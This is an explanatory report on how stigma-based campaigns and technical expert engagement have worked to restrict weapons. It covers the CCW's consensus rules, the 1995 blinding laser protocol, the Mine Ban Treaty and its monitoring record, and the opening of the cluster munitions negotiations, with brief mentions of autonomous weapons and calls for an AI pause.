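# Stigma and technical engagement in campaigns to restrict dangerous technologies

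## What are stigmatization and technical engagement, and how can each change behavior?

Stigmatization and technical engagement are two ways of campaigning for limits on a dangerous technology. A stigmatization campaign publicly tries to attach disgrace to a weapon, practice or actor, so that being associated with it becomes damaging. Its tools include images, slogans, victims' testimony and the naming of offenders. Technical engagement means working with officials, soldiers or company staff on evidence, tests, definitions and legal text, usually without condemning them in public. Campaigners have used both against blinding laser weapons, landmines, cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives), nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2023, advocates of a pause in developing the most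 capable AI systems have faced the same choice of tactics.

Both approaches usually aim at a norm, a shared expectation about what states, companies or other actors may or must do. Most of the weapons campaigns belong to the humanitarian disarmament movement, which seeks to restrict arms because of the harm they do to people rather than to keep a military balance. Its members hope that norms will influence even governments that refuse to sign treaties. Garcia (2015), in *Humanitarian security regimes*, quotes a Geneva activist: "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them."

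The campaigns overlap in time. States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980, and this UN treaty has served as the main forum for several of these campaigns. Its parties banned blinding lasers in October 1995. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992, and states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in 2007, and 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons in July 2017. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and CCW parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Public calls for an AI pause date from 2023.

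Two of these cases sit toward opposite ends of the range, but each drew on both approaches. On blinding lasers, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 instead of shaming governments. Its experts still dwelt on the horror of sudden, permanent blindness, which is a moral concern as much as a medical one. On landmines, campaigners displayed photographs of people who had lost limbs and published lists of the governments that objected to a ban. They also gathered data from field hospitals and argued with generals about whether mines were militarily useful.

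Stigmatization and technical engagement influence governments in different ways. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) distinguishes social pressure, which works on a government's reputation, from lobbying, which works on its beliefs. If this distinction is right, changes in behavior that come from lobbying should last longer, because a government that gives way to protect its reputation has a reason to backslide once nobody is watching.

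### What stigma is

The modern concept of stigma comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 described it as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". An attribute is discrediting only if people treat it as a departure from what they expect of someone, and which departures count varies between societies. The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan later broke the process into four components: people label a difference, tie the label to a negative stereotype, separate "us" from "them", and take status or opportunities away from "them". Stigmatizing people takes power, because labels from a group that nobody listens to have little effect.

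*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applies the idea of stigma to states. One of its examples is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt they seem and influences where aid goes. The ranking is still only a label, because full stigma also requires loss of status and discrimination. By that standard, "killer robot" is so far a label, and it is an open question whether anyone has lost anything by being associated with it.

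Adler-Nissen's main argument is that stigmatized states are not passive. They engage in stigma management, and she sorts their responses into three types:

- **Recognition.** The state accepts the judgment and works to become normal again. West Germany after 1945 is her example, though it took decades, and the Nazi past became a serious political issue there only in the 1980s.
- **Rejection.** The state accepts the standard but denies having broken it. When a far-right party entered Austria's government in 2000, other European countries responded with symbolic sanctions and boycotts. Austrians replied that they had voted freely, as European principles required.
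- **Counter-stigmatization.** The state turns the mark into a badge of pride. Cuba did this with American condemnation of its communism, and built a separate system of honor around its defiance.

How a state responds to stigma depends largely on whether it shares the norm behind the accusation and whether it has the resources to ignore its accusers. A poor country recovering from civil war may have little choice but to conform, while a very powerful one may disregard the accusation.

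Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect*, add two quieter responses. A state can avoid the stigma by hiding the discrediting attribute or staying away from meetings where others will raise it. Or it can evade responsibility by admitting the attribute and blaming an enemy or a dangerous region. They also distinguish between stigmatizing a weapon and stigmatizing its owner, a distinction campaigners tend to blur. Diplomats from nuclear-armed states prefer the stigma to fall on the weapon, but Sauer and Reveraert argue that this achieves nothing unless it reaches the possessor, whose behavior has to change.

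### How shame could change behavior

Stigmatization changes behavior most directly by threatening a government's reputation. Governments care how other governments see them, at least when they are competing for influence. In the early 1970s the United States and Britain did not want a ban on napalm or landmines, but a large majority at the UN General Assembly wanted to discuss one. In 1971 Britain withdrew its own draft resolution, which left out weapons, because its diplomats did not want to be isolated. The pressure kept both governments in the talks, but they steered them toward weak rules, which became the CCW. Reputation can also work as a reward. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) traces how quickly support for the landmine and cluster munition treaties spread despite American, Russian and Chinese opposition, and discusses the role of praise for early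 supporters as well as shame.

A second mechanism, rhetorical entrapment, does not require general disgrace. A government endorses a principle in public, campaigners show that its conduct contradicts the principle, and the government finds it easier to concede something than to disown its words. The concession then becomes the baseline for the next argument. Scholars developed the idea to explain why reluctant members of the European Union agreed to open membership talks with eastern European countries. Supporters of enlargement had held them to the union's own liberal values. *Entrapping Gulliver* applies the idea to 25 years of American landmine policy, during which successive administrations tried to soften criticism by making gradual changes. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would adopt almost all of the global ban without joining the treaty.

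Entrapment works only on those who have endorsed the principle and still mind looking inconsistent. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, asked whether the established theories still fit. They write about EU and NATO enlargement, but the same question applies to arms control.

Stigma can also work through domestic politics. Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's executive director, argued that a ban treaty would make it harder for nuclear-armed states to justify their arsenals. Sauer and Reveraert describe the intended sequence, in which the treaty strengthens the norm against nuclear weapons, the stronger norm starts a debate within the nuclear-armed democracies, and that debate changes policy. Each step can fail, and the sequence depends on a public that can argue with its government.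 In Belarus, by contrast, a small elite decides how to respond to foreign criticism, according to Adler-Nissen.

Stigma can put financial pressure on companies without government action. If banks, pension funds or insurers come to see a product as disgraceful, its makers may find capital scarcer or more expensive. In practice, financial campaigning is often more modest. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, reports that ICAN has worked for several years with an Italian bank that shares information on nuclear disarmament with its clients and encourages them to press politicians. ICAN's reports on companies that invest in nuclear weapons production have also inspired local protests. These examples do not show that any weapons maker lost funding.

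Refusal by staff or suppliers is the route that needs the least diplomacy. Weapons and advanced software depend on people with scarce skills, and some of them may decline work they would be ashamed to describe to friends. Suppliers may decline orders for the same reason. The effect on the developer depends on how easily it can replace them. The campaigners the clinic interviewed say technology workers are among the groups that have backed them, and the early opposition to autonomous weapons came from academics, including a committee of experts on robot arms control that formed in 2009.

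All of these routes can end in defiance. When the norm itself is in dispute, they can also lead people to condemn the accusers instead. The sanctions on Austria ended without the change they were meant to bring about. Austrians took that as a victory, and the episode reduced support for the European Union and strengthened nationalist feeling. Adler-Nissen also suggests that shaming arguably worked against apartheid South Africa but may merely have entrenched the regime in Iran. The nuclear-armed states mostly dismiss the ban treaty.

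Stigma also has a more practical weakness because it needs a clear line between what is condemned and what is not. Most people can picture a landmine and the injury it causes. Rosert and Sauer point out that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and it leaves no characteristic wound. Campaigners who want to stigmatize autonomous weapons therefore first have to define them, which is technical work.

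### How expertise could change behavior

Technical engagement assumes that officials may be mistaken or uninformed, not just unwilling. The ICRC's meetings on blinding laser weapons covered the technology, the medicine, the psychology of blindness and the law. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one, and adopted a national policy against using such weapons. Rosert and Sauer credit the ICRC's educational approach with building the wider consensus among governments. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a government learned something or decided it would lose little by agreeing.

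Definitions can let a government accept a ban without giving up things it wants to keep. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide munitions, and those lasers can damage eyes by accident. In negotiations over laser weapons, France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States wanted to cover only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the narrower version prevailed. Critics could fairly call it a loophole, but it made the ban possible. On autonomous weapons, a similar effort has shifted the discussion from whether machines have free will to whether a system selects and engages targets without human intervention. Article 36, a non-governmental organization, supplied the companion phrase "meaningful human control", which is still vague but is now used by diplomats.

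Officials also want to know whether they could detect violations. The CCW has no verification system. For landmines, campaigners filled part of the gap by publishing regular monitoring reports. According to those reports, 94 states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines since the Mine Ban Treaty took effect. Compliance is much harder to verify for autonomous weapons, because the difference between a legal and an illegal system may lie in its software. An expert who found a reliable test would remove one of the standard objections to a treaty.

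Finally, engagement can supply wording that diplomats reuse. Negotiators treat earlier consensus texts as "agreed language" that they can reuse without starting over, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament office. A sentence that a campaigner gets into one report may therefore turn up in the next, although Ebo and Prizeman also note that some states now contest language they once accepted.

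Technical engagement typically fails through delay. During the talks of the 1970s, opponents of weapons bans called for more study, cited inconclusive science on how much suffering particular weapons caused, and favored expert meetings that would make no decisions. These requests sounded reasonable, and campaigners who believe in evidence find it hard to refuse a request for more.

Engagement also depends on access, which the other side can withdraw. In November 2024, the annual CCW meeting had to proceed informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The clinic's interviewees describe tighter American visa requirements and fewer passes to important meetings. Depending on access gives campaigners a reason to moderate what they say, even if no one asks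 them to.

The subtler risk is that people who spend years inside a process may come to measure success by whether it continues. A weak agreement also allows officials to say that they have dealt with the problem. But weak agreements sometimes lead to stronger ones. When the CCW's parties could agree only on limited new restrictions on landmines in the mid-1990s, the disappointment pushed sympathetic governments and campaigners to negotiate a full ban elsewhere.

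### How the CCW decides

The CCW consists of a framework convention, which contains general provisions, and separate protocols on particular weapons, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. There are five protocols so far, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and can negotiate more protocols.

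Consensus means that no state formally objects, so a government can dislike much of a text, say so for the record, and still let it pass. But a single objection is enough to stop a decision. Ebo and Prizeman report the complaint, which Mexico has pressed hardest, that this amounts to a veto. They note that in some expert groups one government's expert has prevented a substantive report. Defenders of consensus answer that security rules are worth little without the states that have the weapons.

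A 2025 CCW document tells the group of government experts on autonomous weapons to formulate the elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will be a treaty. In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva for a review conference. At its midpoint, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the shortfall to American and Russian opposition.

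Campaigners who are blocked by a consensus rule can move the talks to another venue. The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to states that supported a ban. Talks on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, began under consensus and ended with a UN General Assembly vote in April 2013, with 154 states in favor. Major military powers may stay out of talks that are moved this way. China, India and Russia did not take part in the landmine talks, while the United States attended and tried to weaken the text.

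### What counts as an outcome

Campaigners and their critics often disagree about whether a campaign worked because they have different results in mind. It helps to rank the possible results roughly from easiest to hardest to achieve.

| Rung | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Attention | The issue gets news coverage, parliamentary time or a place on a diplomatic agenda |
| Votes and signatures | Governments back a resolution or sign a treaty |
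| Law | A binding rule takes effect, nationally or internationally |
| Production and trade | Makers stop producing, or governments stop exports |
| Use | Armed forces or companies stop using the technology, including under pressure |
| Finance | Banks, funds or insurers withdraw money from makers |

Finance comes last in the table, but it isn't strictly a higher level than use, because lenders can act before any law exists. Campaigns also don't have to move through the levels in order. The American landmine policy of 2014, for example, changed official practice without the United States signing a treaty. For AI, the production level corresponds to training and releasing models.

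Autonomous weapons show that broad support in UN votes may not lead to a treaty mandate. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to finish their discussions with a view to negotiating. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a further resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later, the Geneva conference produced no treaty mandate.

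A state that has never owned a weapon and has no plans to buy it gives up nothing by signing a ban. It signs because it approves of the rule or wants to please those who do, and its later compliance is not evidence that the treaty worked, because it would have behaved the same way without one. Counting such states makes a campaign look more effective than it was. Their signatures still help by shrinking the future market and adding to the majority that makes holdouts uncomfortable. Better evidence comes from states that had the weapon, said they needed it and changed course anyway, as Britain did on cluster munitions, though even then the weapon may have been losing its military value for other reasons.

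States can also abandon commitments they have made. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer judged that the Mine Ban Treaty had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of antipersonnel mines. By May 2026 the Harvard clinic was describing widespread use in recent conflicts. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the treaty, citing national security, and Ukraine had suspended its application.

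## How were blinding lasers and landmines banned?

In the autumn of 1995, diplomats met in Vienna for the first review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their main tasks were to strengthen the convention's weak rules on landmines and to consider a new protocol on laser weapons. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they finished only the laser protocol, which banned blinding lasers. Most governments had dismissed such weapons as fantasy nine years earlier, while landmines were the reason for the conference. Landmine campaigners got their ban two years later, in a different forum and by very different means.

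### An unfamiliar weapon and a familiar injury

A strong enough laser beam can burn out an optical sensor or damage the human eye. By the mid-1980s American military journals were discussing portable lasers that could blind enemy soldiers. At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. A few interested states objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division and took part in the later negotiations, so this is an insider's account. Sweden tried again at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

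The ICRC's staff began by checking whether blinding laser weapons were real. They searched the specialist literature, decided that the weapons probably were, and in 1989 invited laser engineers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers to a first meeting. A second meeting, in 1990, examined the engineering and the medicine. The third gathered evidence to answer governments that opposed any rule. Those governments argued that a soldier is better off blind than dead, and that blindness is no worse than other battlefield injuries. Doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists went through statistics on war wounds and compared how people cope with different disabilities. Nobody could repair the damaged part of the eye or fit a prosthesis, and sudden blindness often led to severe depression.

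The last meeting, in April 1991, included 37 government officials from 22 countries. They took part in a personal capacity, which presumably made it easier to concede a point. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited deliberate blinding, but the great majority favored a specific rule and suggested adding it to the CCW.

Agreement among experts did not lead to agreement among governments. Later in 1991 the ICRC drafted a resolution condemning blinding as a method of warfare, but several states resisted it, and then the conference that should have debated it was suspended. The deeper difficulty, according to Doswald-Beck, was that many officials could not see why the law should limit the harm soldiers do to each other in combat, though they readily accepted that it should protect civilians. The ICRC's case was even harder to make for lasers, because they are precise and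 do not kill.

The familiarity of the injury helped the campaign against blinding lasers. Few people could picture a laser rifle, but everyone can imagine going blind, and Europeans had seen veterans return blind from the First World War. In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure with a picture of gas-blinded soldiers on the cover. With it, the ICRC sent a sheet answering skeptics' usual questions, including whether a ban would interfere with range-finders. The brochure appealed to horror as openly as any landmine poster did, but the ICRC focused on the injury and accused no particular government.

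### Why the United States changed its position

The campaign against blinding lasers was quiet and led by experts, and it got lasers onto the agenda largely because of the louder campaign against landmines. France requested a review conference in February 1993, after an outcry over mines, and most governments did not want anything to distract from mines. Only persistent Swedish pressure kept a new protocol possible. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union all endorsed a laser ban in resolutions on landmines.

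By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on blinding lasers. Only the United States opposed it outright, but because the negotiations required consensus, that was enough to block it. Human Rights Watch reported at the time that American military lawyers had concluded that intentional blinding was legal. On September 1, three weeks before the conference opened, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations against them.

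Several things happened in those eight months:

- In the spring, the Chinese company Norinco marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes as a major use.
- In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten active or dormant American programs. One was a laser mounted on an M16 rifle, which could blind at up to a kilometer and which the army was about to buy. The researchers later identified six more laser programs.
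- Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had already written to the administration. In July, 51 members of Congress signed a similar letter to the defense secretary.

Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press comment that followed it and further contacts by the ICRC with prompting a high-level Pentagon review. The United States still opposed a ban in January 1995, although the ICRC had held its last expert meeting in 1991 and published the findings in 1993. Rosert and Sauer credit the ICRC's educational approach, which fits the many governments that had been indifferent. But the United States was the one government that could block the ban and seemed ready to, and its position changed just after public exposure and congressional pressure.

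Self-interest probably mattered too. American soldiers and pilots depended on looking through optical equipment, so a cheap Chinese laser rifle threatened them as much as anyone. Explaining the decision in October, a Pentagon spokesman said the United States had a chance to "stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". On October 5, while the talks were still going on, the Pentagon had ordered the army to end the rifle laser program.

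### What the laser ban covers

The negotiators had four half-day sessions and spent much of that time debating single words. The Pentagon's policy covered lasers "specifically designed" to blind. The American delegates said this included weapons for which blinding was only one function. The French understood it to mean weapons that did nothing else, and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC's delegate argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word. The governments adopted the American interpretation, and the protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons designed to blind permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

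Britain and the United States also worried that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder might face war crimes charges. Germany's delegates replied that the negotiators should think about victims. The compromise puts the duty on states, which must train their forces and take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness.

Some delegations wanted a number in the definition of blindness so they could tell whether anyone had broken the ban on blinding lasers. The ICRC brought an eye specialist to Vienna to explain that the standard scale measures blurred vision, while a laser destroys patches of the retina. The delegates kept the number because no other international measure existed, and added a description of the disability.

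The protocol on blinding lasers has two gaps. The first is that it does not ban production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that this would require verification, and negotiators dropped the idea for lack of time. Governments did agree to ban transfers, which Austria had pushed hard for. The second is that the protocol exempts blinding that occurs as a side effect of aiming a laser at optical equipment. If the equipment is a pair of binoculars, the beam goes straight through to the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could call such an injury incidental, but the text leaves room for a government to claim that it was.

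The protocol took effect on July 30, 1998. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, the ICRC called it the first ban on a weapon before battlefield deployment since 1868, when governments outlawed exploding bullets. That description is slightly too simple, because Britain had fitted dazzling lasers to warships in the early 1980s, and American troops took two laser systems to the 1991 Gulf War, though they did not use them. The ICRC itself attributed the blinding of an American soldier in that war to a flash from an Iraqi bunker, according to Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *DISARMAMENT*. But no army had come to rely on such weapons. By 1996 there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser, and Doswald-Beck knew of no other antipersonnel laser program.

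### Making an ordinary weapon disgraceful

Armies had used landmines for generations, unlike blinding lasers. In a 1998 study of the campaign, the political scientist Richard Price described landmines as weapons "of no particular ill repute". Commanders valued them because they guarded positions and borders cheaply. The injuries they caused, including lost legs, were already well known, so nobody needed an expert meeting to establish them.

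Aid organizations working in mined countries warned about landmines. Asia Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children published reports and appeals, and in 1992 six organizations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. By 1996, the campaign had some 600 member organizations in more than 40 countries (Horowitz and Macdonald 2017, *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*).

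The campaigners tried to shift the discussion from the military usefulness of mines to the harm they did to people. They used photographs of amputees, and survivors spoke for themselves. When the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, received it on the campaign's behalf. Princess Diana visited partly cleared minefields in Angola and Bosnia the same year. Campaigners also compared mines with weapons of mass destruction, arguing that both kill indiscriminately and escape their users' control. If the comparison held, the right response was a complete ban, as with chemical weapons, rather than better rules for laying mines.

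Rosert and Sauer, drawing on earlier research, note that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims of landmines despite data to the contrary. The claim was useful because the laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and a weapon that mostly hit civilians would look illegal in itself. The exaggeration, if it was one, did not visibly damage the campaign, because enough civilians were losing limbs.

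The ICRC also joined the landmine campaign, its first public advocacy campaign, while continuing its discreet diplomacy. Its staff were therefore running both kinds of campaign at once, for two weapons, before the same conference. The labels "expert route" for one case and "moral route" for the other describe little more than a difference in emphasis.

Governments began to restrict landmines on their own. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, under a law that Leahy and Evans sponsored, and in 1994 President Clinton called for the weapon's "eventual elimination". Belgium became the first country to adopt a national ban. Each step made it harder for other governments to call a ban unthinkable.

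### Were mines any use?

If generals could say that landmines saved their soldiers' lives, defense ministries could dismiss the moral campaign by treating the suffering in its photographs as sad but necessary. In response, the ICRC commissioned a study from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had worked on mine clearance for the UN, and in early 1996 it invited officers from several countries to review his findings.

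Blagden compared how armies had used antipersonnel mines in 26 conflicts since 1940 with what military manuals said they should do. According to the manuals, soldiers should map and mark a minefield, watch it and cover it with gunfire, because an enemy can clear or cross an unguarded one. Armies often could not do this, especially in fast-moving or civil wars. Laying mines properly was slow, expensive and dangerous to the soldiers doing it, and armies suffered casualties from their own minefields. Blagden found no conflict in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. The reviewing officers agreed that the harm to civilians far outweighed the mines' limited military value, and officers from other countries later added their names.

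One objection to the study is that the ICRC already favored a ban when it commissioned the work and chose the reviewers. "Rarely decisive" is also a demanding test, since hardly any small weapon decides a war, and a mine that delays a patrol for an hour may still be worth having. The United States maintained that mines were needed in Korea, where a large army faces South Korea across a short border. Even without settling the matter, the study made the claim that mines were indispensable a matter of dispute among officers, and ministers who wanted to sign a ban could now quote soldiers in support. Horowitz and Macdonald add that newer technologies had overtaken mines by the 1990s, so major armies resisted only weakly. How much of the outcome this explains is discussed later, in the comparison with other weapons.

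Campaigners used technical evidence elsewhere too. Hospital data on injuries were the first evidence of how widespread the problem was. Without them, governments could have treated each photographed injury as an isolated case.

### The treaty that left the objectors outside

The CCW talks on mines broke down in Vienna and ended in May 1996 with a revised protocol, a compromise that restricted mines without banning them. It treated "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, more leniently than "dumb" ones.

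In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. He had no treaty text and had not cleared the idea with the major powers. Diplomats worked on drafts at meetings in several capitals over the following months, with campaigners present.

The two-thirds voting rule was a major reason the Ottawa process produced a landmine ban, since only governments that had endorsed a ban had a full vote. The CCW worked by consensus, so a government that disliked a proposal could wait until the others weakened it, whereas in the Ottawa process it had to leave or risk being outvoted. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. Under consensus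 rules, they would probably have granted the exception, and other governments would then have asked for their own.

Delegates adopted the treaty on September 18, 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December. It prohibits parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines, and requires them to destroy stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, which armies valued more. The laser protocol also strictly bans one kind of weapon but not a more useful related kind.

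### The record

The campaign's researchers publish Landmine Monitor, an annual report on what governments do about landmines, and most arms treaties have no equivalent. The figures below on stockpiles, production, trade and use come from Landmine Monitor (2025). Those on membership and casualties come from the 2026 edition, as reported in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British charity that clears mines.

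| Outcome | Latest figure | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 162 parties in November 2026 | About 35 states are outside, including the United States, Russia, China and India |
| Stockpiles | More than 55 million mines destroyed by 94 parties | Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines of 2008 and 2010 |
| Production | 12 states listed as producers or possible producers | Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active |
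| Trade | Two American transfers to Ukraine in late 2024 | They seemingly reversed the 1992 export moratorium; Iran has advertised mines for sale |
| Use by governments outside the treaty | Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea, mid-2024 to October 2025 | There are also growing signs of use by Ukraine, a party |
| Casualties | 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 | Up 10 percent on 2024, and the highest total since 2020 |

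The destroyed stockpiles are the strongest evidence of the landmine ban's effect, because armies had paid for these weapons and nobody can lay them now. The production figure is nearly as strong, since more than 50 states have made antipersonnel mines at some time.

The casualty total is harder to interpret because it includes people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured for 2025. Some 84 percent of the casualties were civilians. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The New Indian Express, lists 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. Those two countries, neither of which has joined the treaty, account for just over half of the world total. Most of the rise in Syria came after the fighting,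 as families returned to contaminated land.

The total also doesn't show which weapons caused the casualties. In 2024, home-made mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540. Armed groups that build their own mines can't sign the treaty, and they used these mines in ten countries that had signed it. But casualties from factory-made mines had tripled since 2020 and were at their highest since 2011, which suggests that armies were using them again. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) also attributes part of the 2025 toll to new use, production and acquisition.

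Mine clearance has been slow. Parties had hoped to finish by 2025, but only five have finished since 2014, and 26 of the 32 countries with current deadlines have been clearing mines for twenty years or more.

### States that never joined

Research on the campaign suggests that the landmine treaty influenced more than its members, who may have agreed with it from the start. Price found that campaigners forced governments to justify their mines in public, which nobody had asked them to do before. The political scientist Adam Bower, whose 2015 study Rosert and Sauer cite, credits the treaty with a "social power" that leads even states outside it to comply.

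The monitoring figures give this some support. In late 2025, 31 states were outside the treaty, and researchers recorded landmine use by the governments of four of them. Nineteen of the 31 were not on the list of producers. Some of these states provide only weak evidence. Micronesia and Mongolia have no evident use for minefields and probably would not have laid them even without the treaty.

The United States is a better test, because it had the mines, said it needed them in Korea and did not join the Mine Ban Treaty. It exported none for more than thirty years and moved most of its policy close to the treaty's terms. The export moratorium came five years before the treaty, so the early campaign and its allies in Congress deserve more credit for it than the treaty does. In November and December 2024, the United States announced two shipments of mines to Ukraine. Its restraint had lasted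 while it required little sacrifice, and ended when an ally was short of ways to stop Russian infantry.

Stigma seems to have had less effect on other governments. Myanmar's army has laid landmines every year since monitoring began in 1999 and has recently increased its use of them. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since February 2022. Five European countries have also left the Mine Ban Treaty.

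There is still evidence that the stigma persists. When Thailand accused Cambodia in July 2025 of laying mines along their disputed border, Cambodia denied it, which it would have had less reason to do if it saw nothing wrong with mines. But stigma also depends on other governments expressing it, and Landmine Monitor describes other parties' public reaction to the recent setbacks as relatively muted.

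### What each route needed

The laser ban needed the consent of every government that might build the weapon, because the CCW gave each of them a veto. The text therefore permits range-finders, protects soldiers from prosecution and does not restrict production. The ban also had to come early, because a few years later American and Chinese armories might have held rifle lasers, with officers trained to use them and manufacturers defending the contracts. It has needed very little work since, because there are no stocks to destroy or land to clear.

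The landmine ban could be strict because it did not depend on the major powers. It did need a large number of victims, a public willing to look at them, and a government prepared to move the talks elsewhere. The ban also requires continuing work, and mine clearance and related programs cost $1.07 billion in 2024. Only 5 percent of the international share was earmarked for helping survivors. Campaigners who want to ban a weapon before anyone uses it, as with autonomous weapons, have no survivors to bring to the talks. The ICRC overcame this problem with lasers because everyone already knew what blindness was.

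## How did governments that had defended cluster munitions come to ban them?

Cluster munitions scatter smaller explosives called submunitions or bomblets. Some fail to go off when they land and can kill a farmer or a child years later. American forces introduced the modern versions during the Vietnam War. By the 2000s campaigners had survivors to speak for them, as they had against landmines, but governments that owned cluster munitions had a better defense. They said engineers could solve the problem by adding a self-destruct mechanism that would set off the bomblet if its main fuse failed.

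Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1 or 2 percent of these newer bomblets failed. Clearance organizations had found that 10 to 30 percent of older types failed, and sometimes more. Much of the diplomacy of 2007 and 2008 depended on whether the claim about the newer bomblets was true, because if it was, a sensible treaty would ban the old ones and allow the new ones.

### From Lebanon to Dublin

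In the summer of 2006 Israel fought a 34-day war with Hezbollah and fired around four million bomblets into southern Lebanon. The UN-supported center coordinating clearance there thought a quarter had probably failed to explode, which would have left about a million on the ground. That November the CCW's review conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, and Norway invited willing governments to separate talks.

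Forty-nine states met in Oslo in February 2007, and most of them committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Attendance rose to 68 states in Lima in May and 138 in Vienna in December. After another conference in Wellington, negotiators met in Dublin in May 2008 to settle the text.

The phrase "unacceptable harm" brought together governments that wanted different things. Some took it to describe all cluster munitions, while others took it as a promise to ban only those that caused such harm. About 15 states, most of them American allies, formed a group that diplomats called the "Like-minded", which included Britain, France, Germany and Japan. According to *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's (2009) history of the talks, these governments had to weigh public concern against the wishes of their armed forces and the disapproval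 of the United States. Delegates called the states that wanted no exceptions the "Tee-total" group. Borrie had worked for the ICRC and as a New Zealand diplomat, and Norway paid for the book, so he clearly sympathized with the ban's supporters. But he also attended the talks and interviewed more than 90 people.

The Like-minded kept the CCW open as a second option. Germany proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned munitions with failure rates above 1 percent as "unreliable" and allowed the rest for ten more years. The United States had resisted any negotiation, but in June 2007 it said it would support one in the CCW, without taking a position on what the outcome should be. Some delegates saw this as a way to keep allies from defecting to the Norwegian talks. The CCW has never adopted a protocol on cluster munitions.

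### What Britain had said

Britain had one of the strongest records of defending the weapon. In 2005 it gave the CCW a paper on the military utility of cluster munitions. In 2003 its artillery had fired 2,098 cluster shells in southern Iraq, mostly around Basra. They carried 102,802 M85 bomblets, an Israeli design that governments on both sides of the argument treated as the best of its type. In the Norwegian-led talks, Britain proposed a treaty banning only bomblets without self-destruct mechanisms, so it could keep the M85.

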